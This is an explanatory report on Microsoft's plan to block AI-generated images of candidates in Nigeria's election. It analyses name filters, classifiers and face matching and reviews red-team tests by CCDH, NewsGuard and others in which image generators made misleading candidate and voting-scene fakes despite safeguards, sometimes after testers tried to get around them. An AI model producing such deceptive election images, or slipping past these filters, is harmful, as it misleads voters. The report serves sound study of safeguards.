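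The list also leaves out candidates' spouses and children, and former presidents whose endorsement might win votes. A list of South African candidates would not have included Donald Trump, but TechCabal's *Preparing for Nigerian elections in a world of AI deepfakes* (2025) reports that in March 2024 a daughter of South Africa's former president Jacob Zuma shared a fake video of Trump endorsing the uMkhonto weSizwe party.

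Journalists are harder to protect by name. In a speech reported by Yusuf (2026) in *INEC Makes One Request from Security Agencies, CSOs, Others*, Amupitan included them, along with election officials and political supporters, among the people most exposed to harm during elections. He was talking largely about violence, but a forged picture of a reporter taking money from a party could help provoke it. No official register could identify everyone at risk in this way, and a longer list would also block more legitimate pictures. A rule against deceptive images of any real person would protect these people better than a list.

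### Lawful images that a block would stop

If Microsoft refuses every request that names a candidate, as Leichtman's account of British elections suggests, it will block many lawful images. Leichtman has more or less accepted this. When the interviewer on the Observations podcast asked whether videos of Keir Starmer raised a defamation problem, he said that Microsoft follows the law but does "go an extra mile" to protect candidates. He answers the free-speech objection by saying that the block applies only during elections.

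This reply is only partly convincing for satire. A block on Tinubu that ran from the day of the Abuja panel to polling day would last 94 days, a small part of a four-year presidential term, and people could use Microsoft's tools to mock him before and after. But voters are deciding during those 94 days whether to keep him, so a cartoon of the president asleep on a pile of unpaid fuel bills would have more political value in December than in March, after the election.

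The president of the Senate, the speaker of the House of Representatives and both their deputies are also standing for re-election, according to Akinwale. The block is meant to protect democracy, but it would stop Copilot from drawing the leaders of the government and of both chambers of parliament, even in satire. It would not stop Copilot from faking an image of a journalist who criticises them.

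Satirists can still draw by hand, edit photographs or use another company's image generator, so a block by Microsoft alone does limited harm to political speech. The harm would be greater if every large company adopted the same rule. Microsoft could reduce that harm by allowing obvious cartoons and refusing only pictures that look like photographs, which would answer the objection better than a time limit does. Some cases would still be difficult, such as a fake video from 2024 in which Tinubu announced a plan to buy Chelsea football club because its defeats were giving him a heart attack. It sounds like a joke, but TechCabal treated it as a warning because the words were invented and the clip spread widely. No general election was under way at the time, so a block limited to elections would not have applied to it.

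The block would harm news illustration less. An editor who wants a front-page image of Atiku and Obi as boxers cannot wait until February, so the time limit doesn't help. But the editor can hire an illustrator or use real photographs, which are plentiful for presidential candidates. Real photographs of an obscure assembly candidate may be scarce, but an AI-made portrait could easily mislead readers who have never seen the candidate, so the block would sometimes prevent a poor editorial decision.

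The time limit doesn't help candidates who want to use AI images of themselves, because a campaign needs those images only during the election. A block covering video would stop uses like Imran Khan's AI-made speeches from prison, which Leichtman praised. It might not have applied to Khan himself, because Pakistani officials had rejected his nomination papers and he was not on the ballot.

Many Nigerian candidates have little money. A candidate for a state assembly might want a poster showing herself at a clinic she promises to build, and Copilot could make one free in a minute. Blocking it would favour rivals who can pay a designer. Microsoft could make an exception for candidates who verify their identity, perhaps through the contact details they gave INEC, and could require a visible AI label on the image. Checking thousands of requests would be a lot of work for a company with only one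 person who works solely on elections, which may be why Leichtman has not offered such an exception.

He has not given an end date for Nigeria either. The federal and state votes are three weeks apart, so Microsoft could lift the block in two stages or keep it for every candidate until the second vote. Lifting it for Tinubu and his rivals as soon as the polls close would be a mistake, because a forged picture of a candidate conceding or being arrested could cause serious trouble while officials are still counting. Waiting for INEC to declare the results would add only a few days, but waiting for the courts to decide every election petition could add months, and the block would then be much harder to call temporary.

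## How a list of names can stop an image from being made

A candidate list can stop an image only if software compares it with something, such as the words of a request, an uploaded photograph or the finished picture. Microsoft has not published the design of its Nigerian block. According to allAfrica, the forum's outcome document mentions only that the list will go into Microsoft's "systems and databases". But Microsoft has documented how Copilot handles requests and how Bing restricted pictures of politicians during European elections in 2025. Those documents show where a list could fit, though what follows about Nigeria is inference.

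### One request through Copilot

Suppose somebody asks Copilot for a photograph of Peter Obi in handcuffs. Microsoft (2026) explains how Copilot handles requests from personal accounts in a transparency note dated 18 August. Copilot first runs the request, the earlier conversation and the system message (Microsoft's standing instructions) through several input classifiers, which are models that sort material into harmful and acceptable. If the request passes, Copilot chooses an AI model, which answers using both the request and the system message. Output classifiers then check what the model produces.

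| Stage | What Microsoft documents | Where a candidate list could apply (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifiers | Several classifiers look for harmful content in the request and the conversation | Software could compare the words with the names on the list and refuse if one matches |
| System message | Standing instructions reach the model along with the request | An instruction could tell the model not to depict candidates in Nigeria's election |
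| Model | It makes an image, or alters an uploaded one, "in most cases" | Nowhere, unless Microsoft retrained the model each time the list changed |
| Output classifiers | Classifiers look for harmful content in the response | Software could compare faces in the finished picture with stored photographs of candidates |

Checking the list at the start of this process takes the least computation, because the system can refuse a request before making the picture. The system message is a poor place for the list because some 15,000 full names would add roughly 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) to every request. Microsoft could instead give the model a short instruction and let it look up a name when it needs to.

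The note has one hint that Copilot already uses something like a name filter, which refuses requests that name anyone on a stored list. According to the note, Copilot may decline creative requests that contain "certain terms that could result in problematic content". Microsoft doesn't reveal the terms, so it's unclear which Nigerian politicians, if any, they include.

The best evidence for the design comes from Bing. Microsoft's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), a report to the European Union on the second half of 2025, lists 16 measures that Bing used around the Czech parliamentary and Irish presidential elections. One used "blocklists and classifiers" to restrict AI images of politicians. Another used candidate information from election authorities to shape the safeguards in Bing's products. Together, these two measures sound very much like what Leichtman offered INEC. The report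 doesn't state that the authorities' names go into the blocklists, and Bing also uses election information to improve its search results. Still, an official candidate list is the natural source of names for a blocklist of politicians.

### Matching the name

A name filter needs little data beyond INEC's list, and Microsoft already sells the tools to build one. Developers who use its AI models can create a blocklist by entering the terms they want to block, or a pattern that matches several spellings, and choosing whether to check requests, responses or both. Microsoft estimates that a new term takes effect in about five minutes. If the Nigerian block uses similar software, Microsoft could have added the candidates whom INEC restored on 29 October within minutes of learning their names.

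INEC's list puts surnames first, so software that looked for the exact text would miss an ordinary request for "Bola Tinubu". Microsoft would have to add the forms that people really use, including common short forms and spellings. Each addition makes the filter catch more requests about the candidate, but it can also catch more requests about other people. "Peter Obi" is fairly safe to block, but "Obi" alone is a common Igbo surname and the title of the traditional ruler of Onitsha, so blocking it would stop many pictures that have nothing to do with the election.

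A good name filter would catch almost any request that names a candidate, whatever the picture is for. It would also work well across Nigeria's many languages, because names change little between them. A request in Hausa for a picture of Atiku Abubakar still contains his name, even if the software can't interpret the rest.

The filter's mistakes also come from matching names without interpreting the request. It blocks a cartoon, a campaign poster or a birthday card for an uncle who shares a candidate's name, just as it blocks a forged image of a candidate's arrest. It can't catch a request that contains no name, such as when a volunteer uploads a candidate's photograph and asks for a brighter background.

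### How many refusals would hit the wrong person

The cost to namesakes depends on how often people who type a name mean the candidate. If a filter refuses every request containing a listed name, the share of refusals that hit the wrong person is:

(requests containing the name − requests that mean the candidate) ÷ requests containing the name

All the figures in the following table are invented. They show how the calculation works, and they are not estimates of Copilot's traffic.

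| Invented candidate | Requests containing the name | Requests that mean the candidate | Requests that mean someone else | Share of refusals that hit the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous presidential candidate with a distinctive name | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Candidate for governor with a fairly common name | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Obscure state assembly candidate with a very common name | 200 | 4 | 196 | 98% |

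The same filter is therefore accurate for the presidential candidate and almost useless for the assembly candidate. Many people ask for pictures of a famous politician, so requests for his namesakes are a tiny part of the total. Hardly anyone asks for pictures of the assembly candidate, but plenty of people have a friend or relative with the same name.

Most people on INEC's list are like the assembly candidate. If one in 20 of the 9,692 people nominated for state assemblies had a name as common as the invented one, the list would contain about 485 such names. With 200 requests for each name, the filter would refuse about 95,000 requests for images of other people in order to stop about 1,900 for images of candidates. The real proportion of common names could be much lower, especially if Microsoft matches full names with three parts, but then the filter would miss requests that give only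 two of the parts.

Microsoft could reduce the number of wrongful refusals by blocking a request only if it mentions politics as well as the name. INEC's list would help because it includes each candidate's party and constituency. Suppose that three of the four requests about the assembly candidate mention a party, an office or an election, and that five of the 196 others do too. The filter would now refuse eight requests, five of them wrongly. That is still an error rate of 62.5 per cent, but it inconveniences five people instead of 196. However, one request about the candidate would get through. This seems worthwhile for an obscure candidate, but for Tinubu a plain name match would be simpler and nearly as accurate.

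Microsoft could also apply the list only to users in Nigeria. This would spare people elsewhere who share a candidate's name, but it would not block requests from Nigerians abroad, many of whom follow the election closely.

An older Microsoft safeguard suggests a gentler response than refusal. For DALL-E, a family of OpenAI image generators, Microsoft used software to rewrite every request before the model received it, partly to prevent deceptive pictures of political candidates. *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (The Next Web, 2026) gives 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL-E 2 and 3, but rewriting requests would still work. If Copilot removed the name from the request for an uncle's birthday card and drew a cheerful middle-aged man, the user would lose almost nothing, because Copilot has no information about what the uncle looks like.

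### Judging whether the request is deceptive

A classifier could use the whole request, rather than the name alone, to decide whether the user wants a deceptive picture. This is closer to Microsoft's written rules. Bing Image Creator's content policy, for instance, prohibits content that is "intentionally deceptive" and likely to harm the public interest, including on election integrity, and does not limit that rule to named candidates.

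Microsoft has such a filter in its developer services. According to Microsoft's documentation, image models in Azure OpenAI by default check requests for "deceptive generation of political candidates" and, separately, for "depictions of public figures". Both filters check only the request, while those for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm also check the finished image. The documentation doesn't explain how the software identifies candidates, so it gives no reason to think that the filter would recognise someone standing for the Gombe State assembly.

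The most detailed public account of this design is the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* from OpenAI, whose models Microsoft uses. A language model compares each request with OpenAI's policies before the image generator receives it. A separate model then examines the text together with any uploaded images, to catch harmful edits that neither might reveal alone. It also examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The card covers ChatGPT and doesn't mention lists of candidates. But when Microsoft began selling an earlier model, GPT-image-2, to developers, it said that it combined OpenAI's image safeguards with its own filters, so some requests to Microsoft's services probably go through similar checks already.

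To build a classifier, a company needs a written policy and many examples of requests that people have labelled deceptive or harmless. For this election, the examples should cover Nigerian offices, parties and scandals, in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin as well as English. A candidate list would not be essential, but it could help the classifier interpret an otherwise ambiguous request by identifying a little-known name as a candidate's.

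A good classifier would catch the forged image of Peter Obi's arrest and allow the cartoon of him as a boxer. It could also catch a forged picture of Amupitan postponing the vote, even though he isn't on the candidate list. The promise in the outcome document concerned "misleading" images, so a classifier suits it better than a name filter does.

A classifier that judges whether a request is deceptive would often lack the facts it needs, such as whether the rally on a candidate's leaflet took place. Depending on how strict it was, it would refuse honest campaigners or help dishonest ones. It would also have difficulty with satire, because a deadpan joke reads much like a hoax. It would make fewer mistakes about namesakes than a name filter does, but its mistakes would be harder to predict, and a candidate could not find out in advance which pictures it would stop.

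It is also unclear how well the filter on political candidates works in Nigerian languages. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, only one of which, English, is widely used in Nigeria. It does not specify languages for the candidate filter. Microsoft says Copilot's performance varies between languages and was best in English at launch, but that newer models have improved. INEC could reasonably ask for test results in Hausa before relying on a classifier in Kano.

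### Why names do not identify faces

Neither method helps much if the likeness comes from a photograph. Copilot can edit images that users upload, and Microsoft advertises that the image models it sells to developers offer "face preservation", meaning a person still looks like themselves after the edit. To protect a candidate in that case, the software has to recognise the face.

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a long series of numbers. Engineers train it so that two photographs of the same person give more similar numbers than photographs of different people. They then store the numbers for everyone they want to recognise. The software calculates the numbers for each new picture and reports a match if they are close enough to a stored set.

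A list of names contains no face measurements to store, and none can be calculated from a name. To get the measurements of Sani Ahmed, the 2023 Senate candidate with the common name, Microsoft would first need a photograph it knew was of the right Sani Ahmed. It would also need one for every other candidate. A wrong photograph would be worse than none, because the block would protect a stranger and leave the candidate exposed.

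An image generator can draw Tinubu because its training data included many captioned photographs of him. A model that checks finished pictures may recognise him for the same reason, so having his name on a list could be enough for the model to detect him. A name would not be enough for a first-time assembly candidate, because the model has probably never learned that person's face.

Because of this gap, Copilot would most likely draw a stranger if it received only the name of an obscure assembly candidate. The picture could still mislead voters who don't know what the candidate looks like, so refusing the request has some value. But a forgery good enough to fool the candidate's neighbours would need the real face, which would have to come from a photograph. The name filter is therefore weakest for the candidates Microsoft could not have protected without INEC's list.

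With good reference photographs, a face comparison would catch uploaded pictures of candidates even if the user typed no name. It could also catch a generated picture that looked like a candidate, whether or not the user had asked for one. It would wrongly block pictures of relatives and lookalikes, and it would prevent candidates from improving their own portraits unless Microsoft made an exception for them.

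A longer list makes false matches more likely. Suppose, as another invented figure, that the software confuses two different people once in every million comparisons. It must compare each uploaded face with every candidate, so with 15,000 candidates, the chance that someone who isn't on the list is falsely matched at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^15,000, or about 1.5 per cent (one face in 67). If the list contained only the 36 people on presidential tickets, the figure would be about one in 28,000. Microsoft could require a closer match before refusing, but the software would then miss more pictures of real candidates.

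Microsoft's other policies suggest that it would hesitate to do this. Its chat models that analyse pictures have a default filter against requests to identify individuals. According to *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred*, an answer on Microsoft Learn's question-and-answer forum, software also blurs faces before those models receive a picture, though a forum answer is weaker evidence than formal documentation. Both measures concern describing people rather than making pictures of them, but they show that Microsoft sees recognising faces as a privacy risk. A store of facial measurements for 15,000 Nigerians would be sensitive personal data, and the Data Protection Act would require Microsoft to justify keeping it.

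The most likely design for Nigeria is therefore a name filter combined with classifiers, as Bing used for European elections, without comparing every candidate's face. People can evade all these kinds of filters, and Microsoft warns that Copilot's safeguards may occasionally fail.

### Which products would use the list

Microsoft's documented safeguards differ between its image generators, although Leichtman's phrase "our system", quoted by allAfrica, makes it sound as if the company has a single system.

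| Product | Documented safeguard | Documented use of candidate data from election authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator | Blocklists and classifiers that restrict images of politicians | Yes, for European elections |
| Copilot, personal accounts | General classifiers, a system message and refusal of some requests with "certain terms" | Not mentioned |
| Designer | Copilot's note mentions only changes to requests that make pictures represent groups of people more fairly | Not mentioned |
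| Developer services, including Azure OpenAI | Default filters on requests for deceptive images of candidates and for public figures | Not mentioned |

The Bing report also applies its election measures to Copilot Search, the AI search tool within Bing. Copilot Search is separate from the Copilot app, so the report doesn't establish that the app has the same block. Microsoft describes workplace versions of Copilot in a different document. These versions can also make realistic pictures, since OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 reached Microsoft 365 Copilot on 27 April 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP.

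None of these documents states that a block in one product applies in the others, and there is a technical reason not to assume it does. If engineers train a model to refuse something, every product that uses the model gets at least some of the benefit. But a candidate list changes too often to be trained into a model, so it has to sit in a filter outside it, and Microsoft has to connect each product to that filter. The company could run one shared filter for all of them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes stronger safeguards against harmful images at several levels, "from MAI-Image models to Bing Image Creator" (MAI-Image models are Microsoft's own image generators). However, this description is about harmful images in general and doesn't mention a shared list of candidates.

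The developer services are the hardest case because Microsoft shares control of them with its customers. Microsoft describes all the default safety policies there as configurable, so a Nigerian company that builds a poster-making app on Azure OpenAI might change the candidate filter. A customer can also create its own blocklist, but the list works only in the copy of the service that the customer attaches it to. Microsoft does supply one ready-made list, of English profanity, which customers can switch on, and it could supply a list of INEC's candidates in the same way. Customers who cared about the election could then easily help, but the list would have no effect in the apps of customers who left it off.

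### Labels on the images that get through

Microsoft has a separate safeguard for images that its tools do make. It attaches content credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made, to all images created with Copilot. The credentials use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

When Copilot makes a picture, the software records details such as the tool used, calculates a short code from the image data and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can later check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture or the record since then, the code no longer fits and the check fails. A journalist in Kaduna could put a suspicious file through the Content Credentials website and learn that it came from an AI tool, without judging whether the hands or shadows looked wrong.

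Content credentials don't need INEC's list, because Copilot attaches the same kind of label to an image whatever it shows. They therefore cover people the list leaves out, such as judges and election officials, and namesakes cause no errors. But they don't stop anyone from making or sharing a deceptive image. If Copilot's filters let through a request for a forged arrest photograph, the picture would carry a valid label, and the user could still send it to thousands of voters.

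The label also doesn't show whether a picture is misleading. A candidate's honest poster of a clinic she hopes to build and a rival's fake image of her taking a bribe would both be labeled as AI-made. The label helps only if it stays with the file and somebody checks it. Many online services strip this data from uploads, which is one reason companies add invisible watermarks, signals hidden in the picture itself. OpenAI uses Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark alongside C2PA data, and Microsoft is also pairing watermarks with credentials.

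A voter who receives a picture on WhatsApp without credentials can learn little from their absence. The picture may be a real photograph, may have lost its credentials on the way, or may come from a tool that never attached any.

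## The record of earlier blocks: company reports and outside tests

Leichtman says Microsoft blocks AI images of candidates in other countries' elections, but the company has published almost nothing about how well those blocks work. Outside researchers have tested image generators by asking for fake pictures and counting how many they got. The only clear result on Microsoft's blocks on candidate images is good, but it dates from March 2024 and covers only two very famous men.

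### What Microsoft has reported

Leichtman was partly describing a plan when he spoke to Observations about the British block in about late January, because Microsoft had not yet loaded any British candidates for 2026. He called the company "very disciplined and principled internally" about what people can generate with its tools, but gave no figures for the requests its filters had refused or missed in any election.

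Staffing may be part of the reason. Leichtman does the elections work with a project manager and some help from colleagues. A group that size can collect candidate lists and pass them to engineers, but it is hardly large enough to test several image generators in every country that holds an election.

Microsoft has written more about Bing. In its EU report on the second half of 2025, it used identical words to describe its 16 election measures for the Dutch, Czech and Irish votes, which suggests a standard package that Nigeria might get too. One of the measures is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but Microsoft did not publish the results.

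The report has very little on outcomes. The EU's form has boxes for the impact of each measure, and in the election chapters Microsoft left them empty or answered in general terms. Microsoft said it had no relevant data on the number of policy violations because people can't post content to one another on Bing. That is a fair answer to a question designed for social networks, but it leaves out pictures that people make on Bing and post elsewhere, a risk Microsoft describes in the same document.

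A Microsoft report gives the number of searches about the war in Ukraine that triggered Bing's defences against unreliable results in each country, including 8,298 in Germany and 4,747 in France. It has no similar table for requests for images of candidates.

In the report's one result about deepfakes, Microsoft wrote that it had not, to date, received "an actionable report of deceptive AI targeting elections" on its platforms. Candidates can send such reports through a page called "Microsoft-Report Election Misrepresentation", which is probably where a Nigerian candidate should look first. Nor did anyone alert Bing through the EU's rapid response system, which lets fact-checkers and others flag urgent election content to companies. Microsoft's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) reports the same for the German, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish elections earlier that year.

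The lack of "actionable" reports is weak evidence that the blocks worked, because Microsoft would also receive none if nobody traced the fakes to its tools. A candidate who finds a fake on Facebook will normally complain to Facebook, and may not know that a Microsoft tool made it. Microsoft may also have received reports that it judged not actionable.

### Why refusal counts say little

Two of Microsoft's competitors published figures on rejected image requests after the 2024 US election. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before election day. In *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, Nick Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, put the number for Meta's image generator at 590,000 for the same five people over the same period.

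The numbers show that many people wanted such pictures and that the filters refused a lot of them. They don't show how many requests got through, because neither company published the total. If a filter refuses a share *r* of all the requests for pictures of these politicians, then:

requests let through = requests refused × (1 − r) ÷ r

The shares in the left-hand column below are invented.

| Share of requests refused | Let through, given 250,000 refusals (OpenAI) | Let through, given 590,000 refusals (Meta) |
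|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 2,500 | about 6,000 |
| 90% | about 28,000 | about 66,000 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 590,000 |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 2,360,000 |

The same count could therefore come from an excellent filter or a terrible one. It also rises when more people ask, or when one user tries 50 times, even if the filter hasn't changed. It includes jokes and harmless portraits as well as forgeries, so it doesn't measure how much deception the companies prevented or how much satire they stopped. Clegg admitted that Meta's error rates in enforcing its content rules generally were "too high" and that it too often removed harmless posts, but he gave no error rate for the image generator.

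Clegg also reported, more usefully, that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that Meta's fact-checkers rated during 11 major elections in 2024. This suggests that AI fakes were a small part of the misinformation on Meta's platforms, at least among the posts that fact-checkers examined. The blocks may have helped keep the share low, but so may the ease of lying with a caption or an old photograph. Nigeria was not one of the 11, and AI tools have improved a great deal since.

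If Microsoft reports on the Nigerian block after the election, it will probably be tempted to publish a count like these. A large number would sound impressive but show little about how well the block worked. INEC should also ask for the total number of requests that named a candidate, and for the results of tests in which Microsoft's staff knew in advance which requests the filter should refuse.

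### How Microsoft's tool did in 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that monitors hate and disinformation online, ran a test of that kind in March 2024. It wrote 40 requests about that year's US presidential election and tried each one on four image generators, including Microsoft's Image Creator, for a total of 160 test runs (CCDH, 2024). Half the requests were for pictures of Trump or Biden in compromising situations, such as Trump in a jail cell. The other half were for scenes that could support false claims of fraud or intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster.

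The researchers first made each request plainly, then tried to get past the tool's safeguards. They counted a run as a failure if either attempt produced a picture that matched the request, looked realistic and could mislead people. At least two of three assessors had to agree that the picture was realistic and misleading.

| Tool | Failures, all requests | Failures, candidates | Failures, voting scenes |
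|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 0% | 75% |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 35% | 30% | 40% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 28% | 0% | 55% |
| All four | 41% | 24% | 59% |

CCDH did not print the candidate figures for DreamStudio or for all four tools together, but they follow from its other numbers.

Microsoft's Image Creator refused every request for a picture of a candidate, even when the researchers tried to get around the block. This is the best outside evidence in favour of the Nigerian plan. According to CCDH, the tool's written policy at the time did not prohibit pictures of politicians, so the software was stricter than Microsoft's published rules.

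The same result may not hold in Nigeria. Trump and Biden were two of the most recognisable people in the world, and Microsoft didn't need an official list to know they were running. The requests were in English, and Microsoft has since changed its image models. Twenty requests are also too few to show that a filter is reliable, because one that failed a tenth of the time would still have about a 12 per cent chance of refusing all 20. INEC would need about 300 refusals in a row, across a fair sample of candidates and requests, to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent.

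The same tool did worst of the four on voting scenes. It made misleading pictures in 15 of 20 runs, including a man smashing a ballot collection box with a baseball bat and election workers damaging voting machines. A list of blocked candidates would not have stopped these pictures, because they don't show a candidate. The Nigerian equivalent might be a picture of an INEC official stuffing a ballot box in Kano, which could do as much harm on polling day as a fake picture of an arrest. Microsoft's policy already prohibited deceptive content about election integrity, but the tool often failed to enforce it.

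DreamStudio rarely refused a request, but many of its pictures had obvious errors, so the assessors did not count them as failures. Image generators now make far fewer such errors, so a company with equally weak filters would do much worse in the same test today.

CCDH published its findings on the same day that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, published a letter to the company's board. According to TRT World's *Generative AI tools can create disinformation in elections, report warns* (2024), he wrote that Copilot Designer, another Microsoft image tool, created harmful content, including politically biased content, and that his earlier warnings had not led to enough action. Microsoft replied that it had proper channels for such concerns and that Jones was not on its dedicated security teams. His complaint was not specifically about blocking candidates, but it is a reason to want outside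 tests as well as the company's assurances.

### The same requests for 18 weeks

CCDH's test covered a single point in time, and filters change. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, tested three image services repeatedly from August to November 2024. They had support from Microsoft but did not test its tools. They used an AI model to turn 200 headlines about eight American politicians into 400 requests for photographs, then sent all 400 to each service every week for 18 weeks, a total of 7,200 requests per service.

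OpenAI's service refused 17 per cent of them, and Stability AI's refused 15 per cent. StarryAI, a smaller art app, refused none. The requests came from ordinary news, so many were for harmless scenes such as a campaign speech. This makes a low refusal rate less alarming here than in CCDH's test.

Stability AI's average does not show how suddenly its refusal rate changed. Stability AI refused almost nothing until late October, when the rate jumped to about 64 per cent within a week and stayed high until two weeks after the election. During that period it refused 96 per cent of requests about people on the presidential tickets, but only 31.5 per cent of those about the other politicians.

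This looks very much like a temporary block on candidates by Stability AI, though the company announced no clear change of policy. If so, it shows that a company can turn on such a block within days and catch nearly every request that names a candidate, which is encouraging for Nigeria. But Stability AI waited until two weeks before the vote, when most of the campaign was over, and gave much less protection to politicians who weren't on a presidential ticket, including sitting governors and a senator. An equally selective block in Nigeria would cover Tinubu and Obi but miss most of the people on INEC's list.

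OpenAI's figure is misleading in the opposite direction. Its software refused some requests and rewrote the others to remove politicians' names, and only 1 per cent of the rewritten requests still contained one. A request for a photograph of Tim Walz campaigning would typically produce an anonymous politician instead. So OpenAI let through more than four fifths of the requests but seldom tried to draw the person named. This is another reason to judge a block by the resulting pictures rather than the number of refusals.

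Refusals were also inconsistent. Across all three services, only three requests were refused in every one of the 18 weeks. A single successful test in December would therefore not show INEC that Microsoft's block would hold on 16 January, and repeating the test weekly would be sensible.

A public promise to block particular people is evidently a poor guide to what a filter will do. Before the election, Midjourney promised to block pictures of only two people, Biden and Trump, yet it still made misleading pictures of them in half of the tests in CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024). Stability AI had signed the Tech Accord but had not announced a block on named candidates, yet around election day it stopped 96 per cent of requests about the people on the tickets.

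Greene and his colleagues wanted later studies to compare famous politicians with lesser-known ones, and to cover countries other than Western democracies. A test of INEC's list would do both.

### Tests of newer tools

Recent tests of image generators have mostly had worrying results. In October 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT's new image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, for incriminating pictures of 10 Democratic and 10 Republican candidates in the US midterm elections. The generator made 16 of the 20, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026), and NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) also gives the rate as 80 per cent. One picture showed Ashley Hinson, a Republican candidate for the Senate, at a party with the sex offender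 Jeffrey Epstein, though there is no evidence that they ever met.

The 80 per cent figure is rough because it comes from only 20 requests. If those were a random sample of such requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be a serious failure, because the requests broke OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI told NewsGuard that it prohibits using its tools to interfere in elections and acts against users who try.

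Video seems no safer than still images. In October 2025, NewsGuard asked Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make clips of invented news stories, and it did so 80 per cent of the time.

The October 2026 result matters for Microsoft because the company uses OpenAI's image models. It indicates that a current model can make convincing fakes of congressional candidates, who are much less famous than Trump or Biden. Microsoft adds its own filters, so Copilot might not have made the same pictures, but those filters would have to stop most of what OpenAI's safeguards let through.

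ChatGPT responded differently when Brennan Center researchers asked it for photographs of election fraud. The standard version replied with cartoon-style illustrations, Infobae reported. OpenAI had announced this safeguard in May 2026 for pictures that depict election interference or might discourage people from voting. For Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026), a journalist asked for a photograph of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box. ChatGPT drew an illustration, and did so again when the journalist insisted on a photograph.

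ChatGPT seems to have become better at blocking fake voting scenes but worse at blocking fake pictures of candidates. In 2024 it refused all of CCDH's requests for candidate pictures but made more than half of the voting scenes. In 2026 it turned voting scenes into cartoons but made most of the candidate pictures NewsGuard requested. The testers used different requests and methods, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a company's defences against one kind of fake can weaken even as it fixes the other. Microsoft's promise in Abuja was about candidates, but its tool did worst on voting scenes in 2024, so INEC should test for both.

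ChatGPT's cartoons were not typical of the industry either. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election* that the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Nigerian voters should therefore not rely on chatbots to judge suspicious pictures.

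NewsGuard also identified 30 viral falsehoods about the midterms between February and October 2026, and people used AI-made images to support 23 per cent of them, or about seven. That is a much larger share than Clegg's 1 per cent, but the two figures are hard to compare because NewsGuard counted only viral claims in one election, while Meta counted everything its fact-checkers had rated in 11 elections.

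Leichtman said on the podcast that Microsoft has an arrangement with the National Association of State Election Directors to keep Copilot's answers about American elections correct. But NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Copilot's written answers gave wrong or outdated information on one in four questions about voting, compared with one in 10 for ChatGPT. The figures come from research for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers and was still testing them.

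Answering a question about a registration deadline is different from blocking a name, and arguably harder, but both require Microsoft to get facts from an election authority and apply them with its own software. Its American partners evidently did not solve the problem of applying the facts, and INEC's list won't solve it either.

### What other companies' rules cover

A Nigerian who wants a fake picture of a candidate can use other companies' tools, so the value of Microsoft's block depends partly on what those companies allow. Their public rules vary a lot in detail and age.

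OpenAI has loosened its rules on images of public figures and tightened those on voting scenes. In 2024 ChatGPT was supposed to refuse pictures of any real person, including politicians. In March 2025 OpenAI began allowing images of adult public figures and gave them a way to opt out. It still prohibits election interference, so a forged photograph of Atiku Abubakar's arrest would break the rules, but an ordinary portrait of him would not. This approach is closer to Microsoft's written policy than to the name-based block that Leichtman described in Britain. It gives more freedom to satirists and campaigns with little money, but NewsGuard's test suggests that OpenAI does not yet enforce it effectively.

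Meta went further in 2024 by blocking people from using its Meta AI chatbot to generate media of politicians, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024). Its public position before the 2026 midterms was less specific. NPR reported that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were working to keep their chatbots from producing election disinformation, including misleading deepfake images. A company can truthfully say that even if its tools still draw candidates on request. Google's published plan for the midterms, as Tom's Guide described it, includes directing voters to official information about polling places and deadlines, but that measure doesn't prevent forged images.

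Midjourney had one of the broadest written rules. Its 2024 guidelines banned making images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election, which covered a candidate's own poster as well as a fake image made by a rival. It still did poorly in both of CCDH's tests.

xAI gives the least reason for confidence. It did not sign the Tech Accord, and CCDH's *Grok AI* (2024) found that its Grok chatbot could easily make misleading images about that year's US election. Leichtman seems to share the concern. On the podcast he said that some competitors were less disciplined than Microsoft and declined to name them, but he later brought up Grok's failure to prevent sexual images of people who had not consented. He works for a rival, though, and sexual images are a separate problem from election fakes. He also said that he controls only what Microsoft generates.

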